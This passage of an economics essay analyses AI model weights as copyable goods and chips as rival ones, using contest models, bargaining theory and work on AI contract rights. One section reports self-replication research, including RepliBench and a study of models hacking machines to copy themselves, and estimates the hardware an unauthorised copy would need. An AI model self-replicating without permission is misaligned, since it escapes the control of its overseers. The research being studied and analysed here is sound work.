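Romer had considered a similar objection, that a design is tied to the paper or disk that holds it. He replied that the cost of copying a design is trivial compared with the cost of creating it. By contrast, he treats the ability to add as rival, because the person who has it can be in only one place and training a second person costs as much as training the first. *Embedded Ideas and Economic Growth* (2015), a blog post defending nonrivalry, instead classifies skills as nonrival, because one person learning to solve differential equations doesn't make anyone else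 worse at solving them. Both views can be right if the skill can be copied but the skilled person's time is rival.

Weights fit Romer's description of a design. NVIDIA expects the 865-gigabyte DeepSeek-V4-Pro download to take one and a half to three hours, which is trivial compared with training such a model. A running instance fits Boldrin and Levine's description better, because its chips can't do anything else at the same time. It is also a little like Romer's person who can add, except that a second instance needs no training. The Kimi K3 instance on Moonshot AI's page took 13 minutes to start.

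Boldrin and Levine accept that copying can be cheap, but argue that even a small amount of rivalry overturns the usual conclusion that inventors need a monopoly. In their model, copying takes time, so the first copy is scarce however fast later ones appear. Impatient buyers will pay for that copy, and the inventor will invent if the price covers the cost.

This early scarcity would be brief for weights. If every holder of a file passes on one copy every three hours, one file becomes 256 in a day. Running all 256 as separate instances would take 2,048 chips. Boldrin and Levine assume for simplicity that copying costs nothing except time, but a new instance also needs hardware. Once the weights are easy to get, agents will pay little for them but will still pay for chips. The first laboratory to train a model may therefore earn less from selling copies than Boldrin and Levine's analysis suggests,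 while chip owners earn more.

### How copying a model can intensify a fight over chips

Suppose two agents contest a block of chips. It is worth 1 to the first agent but only 0.4 to the second, which has a weaker model and gets less out of each chip. By the formula for unequal valuations, the first agent spends

1² × 0.4/(1 + 0.4)² = 0.204

and the second spends

1 × 0.4²/(1 + 0.4)² = 0.082,

for a total of 0.286. The second agent then copies the better model, and the block becomes worth 1 to both. Each now spends 0.25, so total spending rises by 75% to 0.5.

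The first agent's chance of winning the chips drops from 71% to 50%, and its expected profit falls from 0.51 to 0.25. The second agent's expected profit rises from 0.03 to 0.25. A copy that would be harmless on its own (d = 0) therefore reduces the holder's expected profit by 0.26 through the contest for hardware. A laboratory that is short of chips has more reason to protect its weights than one with plenty.

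Copying does have an advantage here, since the chips now go to an agent with a good model whoever wins. The expected value of their use rises from 0.83 to 1. But spending on the fight rises by slightly more, and the two agents' combined profit slips from 0.54 to 0.50. The result depends on how far behind the second agent was:

| Value of the block to the second agent before copying | Total spending before | Total spending after | Combined profit before | Combined profit after |
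|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

Copying leaves the two agents worse off in total if the weaker model could get less than half of the block's full value. If the weaker model could get more than half, copying leaves them better off, because they were already fighting almost as hard as equals and now either agent would put the chips to full use.

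These figures are for a block that keeps its full value when both agents have the better model. If the agents sell to the same customers, competition may lower what each can earn from a chip. If the block is worth only v to each agent after the copy, they spend a total of v/2 fighting over it. That is less than the 0.286 they spent before the copy whenever v is below about 0.57, so copying can also reduce spending on the fight.

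Copying a better model can also reduce spending on arms if the agents use their own computing time as arms, because the weaker agent then gives up more output for each hour it spends fighting. In the earlier example of an agent four times as productive as its opponent, the two put 1.25 units into arms between them. If the weaker agent copies the better model and catches up, total arms fall to 1 and each agent ends up with 2 units of output, compared with 0.83 for the stronger agent and 1.67 for the weaker one before.

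A copied model makes a fight worse when it mainly raises the value of chips the agents don't yet have, but gives them less reason to fight when it mainly raises the value of what they can do with the chips they already have. The first case is more likely when the agent that stole the model has very little hardware.

### Do better algorithms make hardware less scarce?

Hardware matters less for a fixed job as algorithms improve, because an agent can do that job with fewer chips. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. They estimated that better algorithms accounted for a factor of about 3 a year, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a 90% interval of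 1.54 to 6.75 for that factor.

Savings from better algorithms can outweigh a steep rise in chip prices. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and had since reached $16,000. If that took 17 months, algorithms tripling in efficiency each year would have multiplied the work each card could do by 4.7, so the hardware for a fixed job would still have become about 60% cheaper.

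*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* also describes an estimate that efficiency grew 6,930-fold between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefits depend on scale accounted for a factor of 2,700, leaving a factor of about 2.6 that was independent of scale. On this estimate, an agent with a few chips gains far less from new methods than one with thousands.

Most agents' jobs also change over time. Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of running the newest models was rising by a factor of 3 to 18 each year, because the models were bigger and reasoned for longer. An agent that only sorts invoices can keep the savings from better algorithms, but one that has to outperform a competitor will probably spend them on a stronger model.

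Suppose the chips themselves are the arms, and better algorithms make each chip-hour three times as effective for both attack and defence. In the ratio form, tripling both sides' arms leaves their chances of winning unchanged, so each still puts a quarter of the prize's value into the fight and saves no computing time.

### When demand grows faster than efficiency

The *elasticity* of demand, ε, measures how strongly demand responds to price. If ε = 1.1, a 1% fall in price raises use by about 1.1%. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) gives the standard rule that total spending rises as the price falls if ε is above 1. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) derives the same condition for AI and calls the result a *Jevons paradox*, the usual name for a case where using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

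The number of chips follows a similar rule. If algorithms let each chip do e times as much work and the price falls in proportion, use grows by a factor of e^ε. Since each chip does e times as much, the number of chips needed changes by a factor of

e^(ε − 1).

With e = 3 and the same elasticity throughout, the results for one year are:

| Elasticity | Work done | Chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.78 | 2.36 times as much | 21% fewer |
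| 1 | 3 times as much | No change |
| 1.10 | 3.35 times as much | 12% more |
| 1.5 | 5.2 times as much | 73% more |

The available elasticity estimates are close to 1. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated a short-run elasticity just above 1 and concluded that the scope for a Jevons paradox was limited. Lisk (2026) estimated about 0.78 or 1.10, depending on the assumed market size. Lisk's figure measures how customers respond when one product's price changes, so it includes customers who switch from a competing product. Total demand probably responds less in the short run.

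On these numbers, cheaper tokens alone don't explain much growth in chip use. In a later version of their study, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. If the elasticity were 1.1 throughout that fall, total spending would only have doubled.

Demand can also grow for reasons other than price, such as when developers find new uses for a model or a newer model can do work that earlier ones couldn't. At an elasticity of 0.78, better algorithms cut the need for chips by 21%, but demand growth of only 27% a year at unchanged prices would cancel that saving. Long-run elasticity may also be higher, because it takes time to build products around cheap tokens. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how lower prices make new kinds of work affordable, so each task becomes more efficient while the overall system stays congested.

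Chip rents, which show whether hardware is scarce, rose for most of 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported in late October that renting an H200 cost 160% more than in January, a B200 120% more and an H100 35% more. The figures come from the data company Ornn by way of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, gives 143%, 111% and 54%. One of the reports may have confused two comparisons, since Asianet Newsable gives 9% to 143% as the amount by which rents exceeded what they would be if chips lost value steadily over six years.

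The rise wasn't smooth, either. According to the Russian report, rents for most chips fell in the first quarter, and the data don't show what caused the later jump. By late November the market seemed to have turned. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a surplus that had appeared within weeks.

None of this isolates the effect of algorithms. Recent efficiency gains didn't prevent a sharp rise in rents during 2026, which counts against the idea that they make hardware plentiful by themselves. Better algorithms, new supply or weaker demand could each have caused the surplus in November. The location of the surplus would also matter, because an unsold server without a power connection can't run any instances.

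### Could a model find hardware for its own copies?

Researchers have tested whether an AI system can *self-replicate*, meaning copy itself to another machine and start the copy running. A system that did this without permission would need both the model's weights and hardware to run them on. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes a model's inclination to replicate from its ability to do so.

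RepliBench, a set of tests from 2025, covers whether an agent can obtain resources, take a model's weights, get the model to run on new machines and persist afterwards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. But RepliBench scored each skill separately, and an agent that can do each step in isolation may still fail when it has to do them in a row.

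*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) tested the whole process, but on a machine the system could already access. The researchers had supplied the hardware, so the result is evidence about copying and setup, not about acquiring chips. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* is, by its own account, the first study to combine breaking into a machine with copying everything the model needs to run.

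That is a significant step, but one running copy doesn't show how many an agent could keep running. A small model can run on a single graphics card, and there are millions of those. A model like Kimi K3 needs eight data-centre chips, or two linked machines with eight older chips each, and the owners of such expensive equipment have good reason to watch for unauthorised use. The agent could rent the chips instead, but at Spheron's November price, each copy of Kimi K3 would have to earn about $1,300 a day to cover the rent.

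Better algorithms may loosen this limit even if they don't reduce overall scarcity. If the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that takes eight chips now would take one in just under two years. The 90% interval for that rate gives a range of about one to five years. This assumes that the memory a model needs shrinks as fast as the computation, which it may not. If it does, the number of machines that could host a copy would grow much faster than the number of chips.

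## Dividing, renting and licensing instead of fighting

An agent that wants more chips can offer to share them or pay rent instead of fighting for them. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why states go to war when both sides could usually do better by settling beforehand. In his example, two people can split $100 if they agree on the shares, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

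More generally, suppose side A would beat side B with probability p, and that by fighting, whoever wins, A would lose c₁ and B would lose c₂, as fractions of the prize's value. A then prefers any share above p − c₁ to fighting, and B prefers letting A have any share below p + c₂. The larger these losses, the more deals both sides prefer to fighting.

If two agents contest an unowned block of chip-hours worth V, each spends 0.25V and expects a net gain of 0.25V. Both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 25% of the block. An equal split doubles each agent's expected gain to 0.5V.

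These savings depend on reaching a deal before either side arms. Once each agent has spent 0.25V on arms, it can't get that back by making peace. If using the arms consumes no further resources, fighting is now worth 0.5V to each agent, so only an equal split satisfies both.

Powell (2006) points out in *War as a Commitment Problem* that an armed peace can be worse for both sides than a fight. Suppose two agents equally share chips worth 100 a month for ten months, and each has to spend 10 a month on defence to stop the other from taking everything. Peace is worth 10 × (50 − 10) = 400 to each. If they fight once instead, each loses 50 in the fight, and the winner gets all the chips and no longer needs defence. With even odds of winning, fighting is worth an average of 0.5 × 1,000 − 50 = 450 to each.

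### Why agents might miss a good deal

Fearon finds two explanations for fighting convincing. The sides may have private information that they prefer to hide or misrepresent, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. He gives less weight to a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, because the sides can usually take turns, draw lots or add a payment.

Private information can prevent a split by making both sides too optimistic. If each agent in the chip-hour contest thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 0.45V from fighting, and an equal split still satisfies both. If each thinks its chance is 80%, each expects 0.55V, and no split can satisfy both.

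Agents could try to correct each other's estimates, but the evidence may be too useful to reveal. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought the chances were even. Fearon explains that Japan couldn't use its war plans to convince the Russians without making those plans less likely to work. An agent that knows of a flaw in another's defences has the same problem, because the other can repair the flaw once told.

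In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Clifton applies this account to AGIs, which are AI systems roughly as capable as people or more so. Such systems might make copies of themselves, let the copies inspect one another, and have them report back only what the bargain requires. But they may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can do this, and an agent that takes time to become more transparent may fall behind a competitor.

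Clifton adds miscoordination to the list of causes. If two agents each make a binding commitment to fight unless they get 60% of a prize, they will fight even though both can keep a promise. Making agents better able to commit could therefore make conflict worse, and could also encourage threats.

Trust is especially difficult if the prize is a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands, partly because its leaders feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. Chips raise a similar problem, since an agent could search for flaws in the other side's defences with the chip-hours it receives.

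Powell shows how this can lead to an attack. Suppose fighting destroys a fraction f of the prize and the sides care enough about the future. The side losing power will attack now if it expects the other side's chance of winning to rise by more than f/(1 − f). With f = 0.2, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough. The side gaining power would like to promise not to exploit its new position, but nobody can hold it to that promise.

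Chip-hours are easier to bargain over than islands because the agents can transfer them in small amounts. Fearon notes that this kind of war can happen only if even the smallest possible transfer changes the odds a great deal. Renting reduces the danger further, since the owner can stop the tenant's jobs and reuse the chips. If the chips would otherwise be idle and electricity costs 15% of what they are worth to the tenant, any rent between 15% and 100% of that value makes both agents better off.

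### When the first to act takes everything

Sharing control of one live system is harder. Two agents could take turns, but the one in control may lock the other out before its turn ends. Powell argues that the sides can bargain even over an indivisible prize, because they could hold a lottery with the same odds as the fight. A coin toss for a system worth V gives each agent an expected 0.5V, compared with 0.25V from the contest. However, the loser can still attack after the toss.

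Suppose two agents want a prize worth V, whichever strikes first has a 90% chance of winning it, and a fight does 0.25V of damage to each side. Each agent then needs more than 0.65V to prefer peace, but there is only V to share. If striking first gives only a 60% chance, each needs more than 0.35V and an equal split works. A strong first-strike advantage therefore prevents a deal unless a third party can enforce it.

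The machine's owner can often settle a dispute by holding a lottery, giving the winner the only account with permission to change the system, and making the loser's agent stand down. Agents sometimes settle disputes themselves, as they did with truces in Anthropic's migration experiment.

Two agents that hold the same key to a balance have the same difficulty, because either can take all of it even after they agree to take half each. An account that requires both signatures would solve this, if they can move the money there before one of them takes it.

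### What a licence is worth

The holder of a file can sell a licence and keep the file. For the nearly harmless copy, with d = 0.2 and t = 1, the contest leaves the taker 0.694V ahead and the holder 0.194V behind on average. With a licence fee of F, the taker gains V − F and the holder loses 0.2V − F. Both do better than in the contest if F is between about 0.006V and 0.306V.

The holder would accept a fee below the 0.2V it loses when the taker gets a copy, because it expects to lose nearly that much even without a deal. At a fee of 0.156V, in the middle of the range, it ends up 0.044V worse off than if nobody had wanted the file. A low licence fee can therefore be a concession to a would-be thief. If the file were completely secure, the holder would want at least 0.2V and the taker would pay up to V.

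No fee works for the exclusive secret (d = 1, t = 0.3), but the holder could pay the taker not to copy it. The table compares the prices at which each deal would be better than the contest. The taker is the seller in the last row because it sells a promise not to copy the secret.

| Deal | Seller's lowest price | Buyer's highest price | Room for a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence for the nearly harmless file | 0.006V | 0.306V | 0.300V |
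| Licence for the exclusive secret | 0.592V | 0.284V | None |
| Promise not to copy the exclusive secret | 0.016V | 0.408V | 0.392V, if the holder can check |

The condition in the last row is hard to meet. If the holder can't detect copying, the taker can accept the money and copy the secret anyway. The holder then has to keep up its defences, so it gains nothing by paying.

Sometimes the holder can detect use even though it can't detect copying. For instance, if a second trader starts using a secret trading rule, the first trader's profits fall. Suppose the secret will last ten months and a copy would bring the taker 0.03V a month. The holder could pay the taker slightly more than 0.03V at the end of each month in which the holder's profits didn't fall. The total would be just over 0.3V, less than the 0.408V the holder expects to lose in the contest. But a visible defence costing 0.3V would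 also deter the taker and might deter the next one too, whereas paying one potential thief is likely to attract others wanting the same deal.

### Selling something the buyer can't inspect

Even a licence that would benefit both sides can be hard to arrange. A buyer doesn't know what a piece of information is worth until it has seen the information, and by then it no longer needs to pay. The economist Kenneth Arrow described this problem in 1962, and it is now called *Arrow's paradox*.

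Suppose a file has a 30% chance of being worth 100 to a buyer and is otherwise useless. Only the holder knows whether it is good. If it is, sharing it costs the holder 40, so a sale would create 60 of value. A buyer that can't inspect the file will pay at most 30, which is less than the holder of a good file would accept. Only useless files are then for sale, and a buyer that realises this pays nothing.

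Two agents dividing 100 chip-hours don't have this problem. Either can check that the chips work by running a standard test, which uses up only a minute of chip time. The agents may find it easier to divide the chip-hours than to license the file, even though licensing would create value and dividing the chip-hours is constant-sum.

Sellers can partly get around the paradox by offering samples, building a reputation or accepting payment by results. Software agents have another option, similar to the mutual inspection that Clifton describes. The buyer sends a copy of itself to a sealed machine, where the copy reads the file and reports only whether to buy at the stated price. The machine then deletes the copy. This lets the buyer make an informed choice without keeping the file, but both sides have to trust whoever runs the machine.

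A borrower also can't prove that it has returned a file. When a tenant gives back rented chips, the owner can see them running its own jobs again. But a borrower that deletes a file in front of its owner may have another copy elsewhere, and testing the borrower's known machines can't rule that out. For the same reason, an agent can't easily sell an exclusive secret outright. A buyer would pay more to be the only holder, but the seller may keep a copy.

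One solution is to sell the use of the file instead of the file itself. An AI company does this when it keeps a model's weights on its own servers and charges for answers. It can cut off a customer that stops paying, but the customer can still train its own model on the answers it has already received (distillation).

### Agents that license data

*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026) proposes that AI agents negotiate copyright licences for creators and users, including terms for access, credit and payment. By April 2026, rights holders and AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals, including one between OpenAI and News Corp reportedly worth more than $250 million.

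A deal of that size can easily cover legal fees, but most works are worth far less. In the nearly harmless case, a licence saves the two sides 0.3V compared with the contest. For a photograph worth $10, the saving is $3, so negotiating isn't worthwhile if it costs more than that. Agents could make such small deals worthwhile if negotiating costs them only a few cents.

They could also cause problems. Jurcys and Fenwick expect miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and want legal rules, technical protocols and institutional oversight to restrain the agents. Collusion is especially wasteful for copyable goods. If the sellers' agents agree to charge $8 for a file that a buyer values at $5, the buyer goes without it, although another copy would have cost almost nothing to make.

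The developer may also be free to copy the work without a licence. In March 2026 the White House's legislative recommendations described training on copyrighted works as fair use, an American legal doctrine that allows some copying without permission, but left the courts to decide. If the courts agree, developers will have little reason to pay for works they can already access, though they might still pay for access to restricted archives. When such a licence expires, the publisher can cut off access to new articles, but the developer may still have a model trained on the old ones.

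### Should AI systems be able to make contracts?

In these proposals, agents trade on behalf of people or companies that already have legal rights. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that future AGIs should have their own rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They propose these rights to protect people, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs are conscious.

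In one game between humanity and an AGI whose goals differ from ours, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if neither attacks. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Attacking is better for each side whatever the other does, so both attack. A contract not to fight wouldn't help, because after a successful attack there might be no court left to enforce it.

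Courts can enforce small contracts, though, such as one where people provide computing time in return for a vaccine. In the model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think a right not to be shut down would be less effective on its own, because it transfers value from people to AIs without creating any, and people might later revoke the right.

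The evidence that trade discourages violence comes from studies of people and states. For example, Hindus and Muslims have less conflict today in Indian cities where the two groups have a history of trading with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares were more likely to vote for peace.

In Salib and Goldstein's model, trade makes peace possible, but fear of an attack can still lead both sides to fight. In their final table, an AGI that expects an attack gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading, and the same is true for people. Cooperation is therefore not the dominant strategy in that table, meaning the best choice whatever the other side does, although Salib and Goldstein write that contract rights could make it so.

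The future trades also have to be worth enough today. The model ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just mean that more trades were necessary, which is true only if the discounting is slight. If each side values the next trade 0.1% less than the current one, even an endless series of trades worth 3 each is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000 today, less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Larger or more frequent trades would help.

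Rapid progress in AI could also undermine a bargain, which in Powell's analysis fails if power shifts by more than the surplus that peace provides. Trade increases that surplus, so it can make an attack less tempting, but a sudden enough jump in an AGI's abilities could still give people a reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein would deny AIs a right to improve or copy themselves, partly because such fast changes could undermine the other rights.

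### Why the case depends on what is scarce

People also need something to offer. Even if an AGI is better at every task, it may gain by hiring people for some of them and using its own scarce resources elsewhere. Salib and Goldstein explain that this works if chips are the limit, because people don't need AI chips to live. If energy is the limit, the AGI may prefer to take the power for itself.

Suppose an AGI can repair a server using 10 chip-hours and 14 kilowatt-hours of electricity, while supporting a human worker for the day takes 100 kilowatt-hours. Hiring the worker to do the repair frees 10 chip-hours but uses an extra 86 kilowatt-hours, so it makes sense if chips are scarce and energy is plentiful, but not if energy is scarce. The long-run case for these rights therefore depends on people and AIs not competing for the same resource.

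The value of the right to enforce a contract also depends on what the AGI sells. In the vaccine trade, the AGI sells a formula, which can be copied, for computing time, which is a rival good. If the AGI hands over the formula first and the buyer then withholds the computing time, the AGI can't take the formula back. The buyer can protect itself more easily by providing the computing time an hour at a time and stopping if no formula arrives. The right to enforce a contract is therefore more valuable to the AGI in this trade.

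Property rights over computers don't stop others from copying a formula. If the first buyer can pass it on freely, the AGI may be able to sell it only once. Copyright or patents might let the AGI charge later users, but would also keep some people from using a formula that costs almost nothing to share. Without such protection, the AGI could still ask for the full price before releasing the formula, or keep developing new ones to sell.
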